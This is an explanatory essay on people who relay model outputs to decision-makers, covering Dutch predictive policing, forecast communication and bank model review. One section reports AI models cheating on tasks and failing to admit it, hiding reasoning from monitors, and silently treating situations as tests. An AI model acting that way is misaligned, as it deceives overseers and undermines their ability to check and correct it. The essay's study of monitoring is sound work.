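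Managers were much happier with a short list that had a reason beside each item. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. The managers gave most of the credit to the algorithm. The fall is weak evidence that the algorithm worked, because the station with the largest fall in the country has probably had some luck, and Waardenburg suggests that criminals may have been moving to cybercrime. The managers gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings to present advice.

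### Curators

By now the officers trusted the police databases more than CAS, and the head of their department told them that human intelligence was by definition smarter than an algorithm. They asked the local IT desk for a tool based on Excel, in which they could label police reports and search them for patterns. The tool had no learning algorithm and made no predictions, but it handled burglary times better than CAS because it used the whole period in which each crime could have happened. The officers formed a view from these reports and then, if they used CAS at all, checked whether its predictions matched that view.

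Managers now saw a single slide with a short recommendation, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain locations. The slide gave no source. The head of intelligence wanted to keep managers out of the choice of tools. Managers looked at their phones during the explanations anyway, and then usually followed the advice.

According to Waardenburg, the managers never noticed that the intelligence officers had replaced the predictions. One manager still praised CAS for giving direction to police work, and the data scientists believed that the intelligence officers were making the system's predictions meaningful. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the fieldwork, reported that police officers increasingly believed algorithmic decisions were superior, even though the recommendations they received were largely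 the intelligence officers' own judgement.

### How the explanations came to be invented

The officers had to give reasons for the model's predictions but could not find out the real ones. They could easily find substitutes in police records, because almost any neighbourhood has some bad locks or a known offender. Managers rewarded lists that included reasons, and nobody checked those reasons against the model. Invented explanations make a prediction look better supported than it is. They can also lead the police to choose the wrong remedy, as in Fred's example of patrols and locks.

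The developers had encouraged this from the start. Waardenburg and colleagues report that the lead data scientist thought someone should explain the output by "echoing what the police officers themselves say". His example of useful context, that drug users might be burgling an area because its houses had poor locks, was a guess. If an intermediary's task is to get a model's output accepted, a wrong explanation can serve as well as a correct one, provided it is convincing.

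The real reasons were probably also within reach, because a logistic regression with 47 variables is one of the easier models to take apart. Waardenburg argues that the size of the data set, the automation and the number of predictions made CAS opaque in practice, even to its developers. But for any red square, a data scientist can subtract the average from the square's value on each variable, multiply the difference by the variable's weight, and rank the results. A contribution of 0.7 doubles the odds of a crime. Producing the "top three" that the officers asked for would have been a small programming job.

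Such a ranking can mislead because influence is divided almost arbitrarily between closely related variables, such as the numbers of male and female inhabitants. Answering Fred's question required only the total influence of the 28 crime variables and that of the 19 population variables. From these totals, the officers could have seen when a story about wealthy residents had no support in the model, though not why burglars chose a street.

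The obstacle was therefore largely organisational. The data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to police managers. With more contact, they might have fixed the burglary times and built the tool. This makes the study weaker evidence that machine learning can't be explained, but it doesn't make the officers' behaviour less likely elsewhere, because an intermediary who can't get the reasons for a model's output is under the same pressure to invent them whether the cause is mathematics, a vendor's secrecy or an unresponsive developer.

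### Was the officers' advice worse?

The officers' method may well have been better than CAS, because they used many more sources and could take account of things like a burglar's arrest. But they seem to have judged their method by how well they could explain it, and nobody appears to have checked whether it matched later crimes more closely than CAS did.

Without a test, managers could not tell whether CAS, the officers, both or neither were worth the money. The police could have run one by drawing up three lists of the same total area each week: the squares CAS rated highest, the officers' choices, and the places with the most burglaries in recent months. They could then have counted the burglaries that followed in each. Because patrols may deter burglars, the lists would have had to stay hidden from the people who directed patrols, as in a hospital's silent trial.

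The secrecy would have been harmful even if the advice had been good, because managers who credit an algorithm with halving burglary have reason to expand it or cut the staff who are actually doing the analysis.

The study covers one station, with an intelligence department of about 15 people. One researcher, Waardenburg, made all the observations, and she became so involved in the department that she taught new officers to use CAS. There is some sign that the pattern was wider. She also attended regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, and near the end of the fieldwork the officers there collectively stressed the need to replace the predictions. It is unknown how many stations did so, or how many told their managers.

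### Asking a language model why

The Dutch officers had a map that did not include reasons. Someone who works with a language model can ask it for reasons and get a fluent answer, but that answer may not be true. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models for cheating, which means pursuing a task by unintended or unauthorised means. AISI found that every model it tested this way attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. An intermediary who passes on a model's account of itself can therefore repeat the officers' mistake without inventing anything.

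The text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers, can be better evidence, though in the same tests the cheating often went unmentioned there too. This text is also becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An intermediary who reads the written reasoning may now miss much of what produced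 the answer.

Interpretability researchers try to get around this by examining a model's internal activity directly. The team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to explain fully how such models work. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team has now turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

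*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer methods for turning a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The method trains two copies of the model together. The first describes a snapshot of the internal activity in words, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. Closer matches earn a higher reward, so uninformative descriptions score badly. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped to reveal cases in which the model had treated its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

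The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, and the researchers say only that they "read as plausible interpretations". The intelligence officers' lists also read as plausible, but the researchers checked their findings with other methods and the officers did not. Lindsey argues that, as models put less of their thinking into words, improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect their internal activity becomes more urgent. But researchers still have a poor understanding of what many monitoring techniques can and cannot do, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). An intermediary who relies on one of these tools therefore also has to explain the tool's limits to the decision-maker.

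Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons, the small units of computation, in even the largest models. If this is right, explanations of single decisions should become easier to check, although someone would still have to trace which of the many neurons mattered for the recommendation a manager was considering.

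For most organisations, the more immediate problem is getting access to the model's internal activity, which these methods need. A police force or hospital that uses a model through a supplier's service usually cannot see it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models, so organisations that run one of these models could try it. Elsewhere, intermediaries are less able to find out why a model produced an output than the Dutch officers were, because the Dutch police had their model's 47 weights on file.

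## Stating a limit so that it can change a decision

The reasons the Dutch officers gave shaped police work, although nobody had checked them against the model. A warning can also be accurate and still leave a decision unchanged. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm's track were no help to the Corps. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) quotes him as saying, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to any model that estimates a risk.

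### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to work out when a forecast should change a decision. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to work published in 1952 and 1977. Protection costs C whether or not the bad event happens, and meeting the event without protection costs L. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection pays when

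p > C ÷ L

Suppose that protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth buying when the risk is above 10%. A model puts the risk at 5%. A manager who trusts the model expects doing nothing to cost 5 on average, and so does nothing. The intermediary has looked up past cases of this kind and found that the loss occurred in 15% of them. Doing nothing therefore costs 15 on average, and the manager should protect. Over 100 such decisions, doing nothing leads to 15 losses and costs 1,500, while protecting every time costs 1,000, so the correction saves 500.

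Even so, 85 of the 100 precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who sees nearly six false alarms for every real event may decide that the intermediary was wrong, so the intermediary should say beforehand how many to expect. Counting unnecessary precautions also helps people who can't put a price on a loss, such as a death. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary precautions to prevent one loss, and most commanders could say whether they would accept that.

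The rule assumes that protection always works and that only the average cost matters. If a single loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm should protect at lower probabilities. The rule also needs calibrated forecasts. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast but does not use it directly as an operating threshold. Someone who compares a forecast with C ÷ L without knowing how reliable it is takes the forecast "at face value" (*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, 2015), as the manager in the example did with the 5%.

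### What an intermediary is worth

The correction from 5% to 15% is not worth the same to everyone. If the loss stays at 100, the saving depends on the price of protection:

| Cost of protection | Choice at 5% | Choice at 15% | Saved over 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Protect | Protect | 0 |
| 6 | Do nothing | Protect | 900 |
| 10 | Do nothing | Protect | 500 |
| 14 | Do nothing | Protect | 100 |
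| 20 | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, the correction is true but doesn't help the manager, who would make the same choice either way. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) compared several kinds of rainfall forecast and found that the most useful kind also depended on the user's ratio of cost to loss. An intermediary therefore has to find out how much protection and failure would cost before choosing which limits to report.

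For an intermediary who warns that a model understates a risk, the value over a year is

value = R × (pL − C) − W × (C − qL) − S

R is the number of decisions that the warnings improve, and p is the true probability of the event in those cases. W is the number that mistaken warnings make worse, and q is the true probability of the event in those cases. S is the cost of the post. If the model overstates a risk instead, each good correction saves C − pL, because the manager stops buying protection that isn't worth its price.

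If no message could change a decision, R and W are zero and the organisation still pays S. Otherwise, the gain grows with the number of decisions, the stakes, and the size of the model's error once it crosses the threshold. If C and L are ten times larger, the 500 becomes 5,000 for the same salary.

In the example, each correct warning gains 5, and each mistaken one, given when the true risk was 5%, loses 5. If the intermediary gives 100 warnings a year and the post costs 300, 80 of them must be correct to break even. Mistaken warnings may also do harm later. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, suggest that past false alarms may be one reason people ignore weather warnings.

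The formula can overstate the intermediary's value if the comparison is too easy. If every case that the model marks 5% really carries a 15% risk, one memo or one fix to the model would capture the whole gain. A person is more useful when the model gives the same figure to cases with different risks. Suppose the model gives 5% for 1,000 cases, of which 900 really carry a 4% risk and 100 carry 15%. The average is 5.1%, so the model would pass a calibration test. Always protecting costs 10,000 and never protecting costs 5,100. An intermediary who can pick out the 100 risky cases reduces the cost to 4,600. That saves 500 compared with the cheaper of the two blanket policies, the baseline that the road-icing researchers also use.

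An organisation can check the result afterwards by counting hits, false alarms and misses. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of short-range rain forecasts, gives the sum:

average expense = [(hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L] ÷ number of decisions

If the organisation also records what each manager would have done on the model's figure alone, it can work out what both decisions cost and see whether the intermediary saved anything. But when a precaution works, nobody may be able to tell whether the warning was right or a false alarm. A thermometer can show whether a salted road would otherwise have iced over, but few business decisions leave such clear evidence.

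### Words for probabilities

This arithmetic helps only if the decision-maker hears the probability the intermediary meant. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a misunderstanding of this kind. In March 1951, his board at the CIA approved an estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the planners had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

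Readers interpret some phrases more consistently than others. The CIA later published a survey in which about 80% of analysts and of policymakers put "unlikely" within ten percentage points of 20%. Only about half of each group agreed that closely on "serious possibility". Small additions also reduced agreement, which fell among analysts from 80% for "unlikely" to 68% for "seems unlikely".

The largest test used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "unlikely" as less than 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and wrote the probability they thought each one expressed. In every sample, the answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.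 Readers who make this error will overreact to unlikely risks and underreact to likely ones.

Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", raised the share of people who read the phrases as intended from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The comparison group had the IPCC's conversion table available, so a glossary is a poor substitute for a number beside the word. Even with the numbers, 60% still misread the phrases. Budescu also proposes redefining the words to match ordinary usage, which raised the share of consistent readings in British and Australian samples from 26% to about 40% without any numbers in the text.

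Calling a low-probability event "unlikely" also directs attention to the event not happening. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants inferred less scientific consensus behind an outcome when the text called it "unlikely" than when it spoke of "a small probability". Kent had noticed a similar problem. A 30% chance of something important matters a great deal, but a reader who sees it described as "improbable" will probably dismiss it. Most limits that an intermediary reports are of this kind, including the 15% risk in the example, which is unlikely but still calls for action.

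### An experiment with salt

People can read a probability correctly and still not know what to do with it. LeClerc tested this with 304 students at the University of Washington, who played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting cost one sixth as much as the penalty, so it made financial sense when the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The students earned a few dollars in cash if they managed the budget well.

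Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw that chance as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group got advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule without explaining it. The results below are for the roughly 150 students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The shortfall is the difference between their average decision and the best possible one. The last two columns cover days with a 10–16% and a 17–23% chance of freezing.

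| Forecast | Shortfall per decision | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted just below the threshold | Failed to salt just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| With percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| With days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Seeing percentages improved the students' decisions by more than $100 a day and raised their trust. But when the chance was just above the 17% threshold for salting, students who saw percentages failed to salt more often than those who saw only a temperature, apparently because a 20% chance sounded too small to spend money on. The few who named a cut-off in percentages put it at about 31% on average. Of the 155 students who saw probabilities, only two described anything like dividing the cost of salting by the penalty, which gives the 17% threshold.

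A student who always followed the advice would have had no shortfall, but the group that received it did not do significantly better than the group given only a temperature. So a recommendation alone can fail, as can a number alone. An intermediary can give both, along with the threshold that connects them: "When the model gives 5% in cases like this, the event happens about 15 times in 100. Protection is worthwhile above 10%, so I would protect."

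The benefit of numbers also depended on the students' earlier experience with the forecasts. Among those who started with the less accurate forecasts, the format made no significant difference, and they trusted the better forecasts less when these came later. The participants were students playing for small sums, not executives, but a manager who has already seen a model perform badly may likewise get little from a better-worded warning.

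### The intelligence standard

US intelligence agencies now have an official vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It divides probability into seven bands:

- almost no chance: 1–5%
- very unlikely: 5–20%
- unlikely: 20–45%
- roughly even chance: 45–55%
- likely: 55–80%
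- very likely: 80–95%
- almost certain: 95–99%

The directive also distinguishes likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the evidence behind the estimate. An analyst may estimate a 15% chance of an attack from excellent sources or from one rumour. The directive forbids stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence because readers may confuse them, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is very unlikely". Analysts must also explain where the uncertainty comes from, what follows if an assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, which signs would change the estimate. These rules suit reports on models well, since a hospital executive can use a statement such as "this rests on 40 past cases, and a change in the laboratory's equipment would make me recheck it".

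The directive's bands suit intermediaries less well. Risks of 6% and 15% are both "very unlikely", so an intermediary who followed the directive exactly could not express the correction in the worked example. A boundary is useful at the decision-maker's own threshold, which a general table cannot specify. The directive also lets an analyst write "unlikely" without a number, although the word means 20–45% in the directive, less than 33% in an IPCC report and about one chance in four to Kent.

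Compliance seems patchy. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the framework. The field has long resisted numbers. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, and a CIA article written almost 40 years later describes the agencies as still looking for better ways to convey uncertainty. The Cipher Brief article proposes four wider bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That may be true of foreign leaders, but someone who works with a model often has hundreds of logged predictions to count, and so has less excuse for using words alone.

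### Forecasters beside emergency managers

The US National Weather Service has tried to solve the problem by putting the forecaster in the same room as the decision-maker. Its forecasters used to spend much of their time on a single most likely forecast. Since 2026 they have also concentrated on explaining a range of possible outcomes, according to Main's *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026*. Some of the guidance now comes from AI. In *Written Testimony of Taylor Jordan*, Jordan (2026) told Congress that the service's parent agency had combined an AI-based set of forecasts with its conventional one, which gives forecasters probabilities to pass on.

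Ken Graham, the service's director, wanted to station specialists permanently in at least 69 places: the 50 state emergency operations centres, ten regional headquarters of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and nine Coast Guard districts. The specialists would also help with training and planning in quiet weather, so that officials knew and trusted them before a storm. Harvey (2025) reports in *Trump cuts derail plan to put meteorologists on front line of disasters* that the first post under this plan began in Virginia in November 2024.

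The evidence that this works consists mostly of stories. In April 2023 a local weather office sent a meteorologist to work from Virginia Beach's emergency operations centre during a music festival. A tornado that nobody had forecast damaged more than 100 homes, but the meteorologist helped to spot it in time to evacuate the festival, and no one died. The city's emergency director was impressed enough to hire a private weather service. In August 2026 Hurricane Lala hit Hawaiʻi County, and two people died in the storm. The forecaster Sean Miller has worked with county officials since June 2024, and the mayor told Big Island Now (*In Hawaiʻi County’s Emergency Operations Center, officials rely on weather information*, 2026) that Miller had recommended stronger precautions than the Honolulu office and had been right.

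Miller could explain what the storm would do on that mountain, which is the kind of local limit a general forecast leaves out. But people remember the storms the embedded forecaster got right, and neither story shows what officials would have done without one. A fair test would compare evacuations, false alarms and losses in similar counties with and without embedded staff. The Hawaiʻi case also carries the risk of conflicting information, which Huffman warns in *Multi-State Coordination and Embedded Support for State and Federal Partners* makes people reconcile the differences instead of acting. An embedded forecaster who disagrees with the home office has to settle or explain the disagreement before officials start comparing the two.

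The service then lacked the staff to carry out the plan. A federal hiring freeze began in January 2025, and the service lost about 600 staff in the following months. It had already chosen a meteorologist for the Texas emergency management division but left the post unfilled. That July, floods in central Texas killed at least 135 people. No evidence links the deaths to vacancies at the weather service. The Texas division had its own meteorologists, and leaders in the worst-hit county missed state briefings and slept through the start of the flood.

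Recruitment has since restarted. *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the service had made about 274 of 450 authorised hires but still had more than 300 fewer people than at the start of 2025. Most of the vacancies are for entry-level staff, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. A newcomer is poorly placed to tell a governor that the model is wrong. Huffman reports that in 2026 some states had a specialist in place, others expected one within 60 to 90 days, and others had no date.

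Because of the shortage, each post costs much more than its salary. Before the 2026 football World Cup, the service planned to move forecasters to the host cities. Current and former staff told the Miami Herald that this could delay warnings elsewhere or cause offices to miss them. In the formula above, S should therefore include the work the intermediary would otherwise have done.

### Messages that fail

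A caveat on every output is easy to write, but it doesn't help a manager decide when to protect. "The model may be wrong" applies equally to cases where protection is worthwhile and cases where doing nothing is right. Readers also stop paying attention to a caveat they see constantly. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and warned that a string of trivial "possibles" would make readers less alert to the one that mattered. An intermediary who can't estimate a probability can still give the threshold: "I can't estimate this risk, but protection is worth buying if you think it is above 10%."

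A number without a range can hide the risk. One of LeClerc's sample forecasts gives an expected low of 35°F, with a 20% chance of 32°F (freezing) or less. The road manager should salt, but 35°F on its own suggests a safe night. A range around a probability matters less, because the cost-loss rule depends only on the average. It becomes useful if the decision-maker can wait. An estimate of "about 15%, but anywhere from 5% to 30%" justifies spending a day collecting more data if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 50%.

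Technical measures fail because the decision-maker can't compare them with anything. A hospital executive can't decide whether to assign staff to respond to a sepsis model's alerts by knowing that its area under the curve is 0.63, but can by knowing the number of false alarms per true case. The National Academies make the same point about weather forecasts, where formats that suit the scientists who develop a forecast may be unusable for people with less specialised training. Intermediaries are prone to using technical measures because they usually learned about the limit that way.

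Even a well-worded warning can change as it passes through an organisation. An intermediary's 15% might become "unlikely" in a department's summary and "low risk" on the executive's slide. Both wordings are defensible, but neither shows that the risk exceeds the threshold. Kent found that careful drafting gave little protection when a director of the CIA could rewrite the sentence at the final meeting. Another time, analysts had to produce tables about a weapons stockpile using almost nothing but guesswork. They feared that someone would separate the tables from the warnings, so they printed across them in red that nobody should use them without the cautionary text. Putting a number and a recommended action in the same sentence also helps protect a warning, because an editor who wants to soften it has to change the figure.

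Some warnings reach decision-makers undistorted and still have no effect. US intelligence agencies warned in 1990 that Yugoslavia was heading for war, and policymakers ignored them. CIA's *Unheeded Warning of War* concludes that analysts need to engage with policymakers and understand their priorities for a warning to lead to action. It contrasts this approach with an older one, associated with Kent, that kept analysts at a distance from policy. The cost-loss rule favours engagement, since an intermediary can learn the burden of protection and the damage from failure only by asking the people who will bear them. But an adviser who works closely with a commander may come to share the commander's hopes for the plan.

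## Independence and standing: how banks challenge their models

Banks guard against that kind of closeness by having people who neither built a model nor profit from it review it. US regulators want these reviewers to provide "effective challenge". In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how to organise this in guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks spent heavily on review staff, documentation and regular checks to satisfy it. In April 2026, the regulators replaced it with a shorter, looser document, SR 26-2.

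### From the inventory to the board

Suppose a bank builds a model to rank mortgage applicants by the risk that they won't repay. The bank records the model in an inventory, a list of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people who built and tested it, and the date of the next review. One department keeps the list for the whole bank, partly because models can fail together. If ten models rely on the same forecast of house prices, an error in that forecast affects the results of all ten.

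The bank then decides how much scrutiny the model deserves. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), this depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. Materiality reflects how much business depends on the output and what the bank uses it for. A model used to decide on billions of dollars of mortgages would get a full review, while one that predicts queues in branches might need only an occasional check that it still works.

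Validators who did not build the mortgage model examine its design and data, and change the inputs slightly to see whether the results change sharply. They compare its predictions with what borrowers did in a period the developers did not use. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and count how often loan officers override it. The 2011 guidance treats frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, as a sign that the model needs rebuilding. The Dutch police kept no such count, so their managers never learned that intelligence officers were deleting most of the crime predictions.

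The validators' report opens by summarizing the model's purpose, test results and main limitations. It might approve the mortgage model for ranking applicants but forbid its use for forecasting losses in a recession. Under SR 11-7, a bank should not use a model with serious faults until they are fixed, except under tight constraints. Control staff should have the authority to restrict a model. They can also let a business use one temporarily before validation is complete, provided there is a deadline for finishing it.

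A business manager who disagrees can appeal, typically to the chief risk officer and then to a committee of executives. Senior managers report the largest model risks to the board, which decides whether the total is acceptable. Internal auditors check the reviewers by finding out whether the validation happened on time and whether anyone enforced the limits. They don't repeat the validation.

### Expertise, independence and standing

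The 2011 guidance based effective challenge on competence, incentives and influence. The 2026 version calls these conditions expertise, independence and organisational standing, and a reviewer needs all three.

A model's developer usually has the most expertise but also a stake in whether the model is approved. The managers who use the model know the business, but the 2011 guidance gives reasons not to rely on their criticism. They concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and they rarely object to an error in their favour. They may also think a model is safe simply because decisions based on it have made money so far.

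An independent reviewer without expertise can confirm that every form is signed but miss an error in a formula. The reviewer needs to understand the business as well as the mathematics, because a correct formula may still be unsuitable for the loans being modeled.

A reviewer with expertise and independence but no standing writes accurate reports that nobody acts on. A reviewer with standing but no expertise can block sound models, and traders may then move their calculations into spreadsheets that are never recorded in the bank's model inventory.

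The regulators' 2011 test for influence was whether validation had changed models or how people used them. A chief executive can apply it by asking for the last five models that reviewers restricted, rejected or sent back. If there are none, either the reviewers have no influence or the developers are exceptionally good.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had an independent review group in 2012, when its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion. The office's London traders had built up such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default, that competitors nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The main public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), published two months after the bank's own task force reported.

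The bank limited the traders partly through value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, in this case 5%. In January 2012 the traders' positions pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. According to the request, an improved model would soon reduce the figure. The new model took effect at the end of the month, and the office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

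The task force found that the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. Staff in the investment office pressed the review group to hurry. The task force saw some evidence that the group did rush, and thought it might have become more willing to overlook operational flaws. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the correct result is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

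The task force reported that the review group had required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with actual results. More back-testing might have revealed the fault. Losses should exceed a correct 5% model's figure on about one day in 20. If a model reports half the true value at risk and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed its figure on about four days in 20. A correct model would have four or more such days in a month less than 2% of the time, compared with about 60% for the faulty one.

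A different model gave a much better warning, estimating possible losses at $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as "garbage", according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings on the investor site Insider Monkey. The office had accepted the new model, which halved its measured risk, but rejected the one that was nearly right. Regulators had warned about this one-sided scepticism nine months before the new model took effect. The traders also had a motive. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, a trade press article, describes efforts to reduce the capital the bank had to hold against the positions.

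Other warnings had no more effect. By 17 April, the positions had exceeded one risk limit for 71 days and were 1,074% above it. When asked about a group of breached limits in February, Ina Drew, who ran the office, had called the limit old and outdated and agreed to raise it. According to the newspaper Dawn's report on the Senate findings, senior managers heard about the bad bets for months but did little to curb them. In May, the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

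JPMorgan therefore had reviewers outside the trading office and a route to the chief executive. But the reviewers gave way when the business pressed them, and the message that reached the chief executive presented the new model as a solution.

### Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank, managers changed an assumption in an existing model. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on this risk since 2017.

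The bank's model estimated how much its net worth would fall if rates rose. The estimate depended on how long depositors would leave their money, because stable deposits at a low interest rate become more valuable to a bank as market rates rise. In April 2022 the bank assumed that deposits would stay longer, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. The model's estimate of the risk then fell, although the bank had not sold any bonds or bought any protection against rising rates. The review called the change poorly supported, since the bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown quickly and its customers were unusual.

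A simplified example shows how much one assumption can change a model's result. A bank has $100 billion of assets, which lose 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, and $92 billion of deposits. If the model assumes that the value of the deposits as a debt falls 1% per point, a two-point rise costs the bank $8 billion on its assets and saves it $1.8 billion on its deposits. The net loss of $6.2 billion wipes out most of its $8 billion of net worth. If the model assumes 3% per point, the saving is $5.5 billion and the estimated net loss is $2.5 billion, less than a third of the bank's net worth.

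The chief risk officer left the role that April, and the bank had no replacement for about eight months. So for most of the year in which rates rose fastest, no chief risk officer could question the new assumption before the board. Managers had changed the assumption before the vacancy or just as it began, so the vacancy can't have caused the change. In 2022 the bank also removed some of its protection against rising rates because managers had become more worried about falling ones. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

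A replacement would have needed standing as well as a title. The directors had seen years of breaches and had not forced a lasting change, and an officer who told them the new assumption was wrong would have been asking them to give up profits to fix a problem the model no longer showed.

### What the regulators changed in 2026

SR 11-7 applied during both failures. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew it. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares it with the replacement, and these are the main differences for reviewers:

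| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Over $1 billion in assets, as the FDIC applied it | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | Supported by separate reporting lines and by pay tied to the quality of reviews | Enough to keep reviewers objective |
| Reviewers' authority | Explicit power to challenge developers and restrict models | Standing and influence to get changes made |
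| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Board | Approves the policy and reviews it each year | No detailed duties |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

SR 26-2 also states that regulators will not criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The new definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The spreadsheets behind JPMorgan's model would still count, because they carried out a statistical method.

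Supporters of the change argue that banks and examiners had turned advice into a checklist. Orrick reports complaints that they applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year. Documenting trivial models takes time away from dangerous ones. Banks also lose out when they leave a good model unused, and the American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* credits the new guidance with recognising this.

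The regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, regardless of how the bank is organised. The change from the 2011 guidance is smaller than it seems, because that guidance also said that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by results. JPMorgan's experience supports this, since the bank had a separate review group and still approved a faulty model.

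The argument against the change is that it weakens reviewers' position. A validator facing an impatient head of trading could once say that examiners would criticise the bank for skipping a test. Now the validator has to persuade, on the merits alone, someone who probably earns more and has better access to the chief executive. The OCC has separately set a stricter standard for when examiners may issue a formal criticism of any kind, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap such policies.

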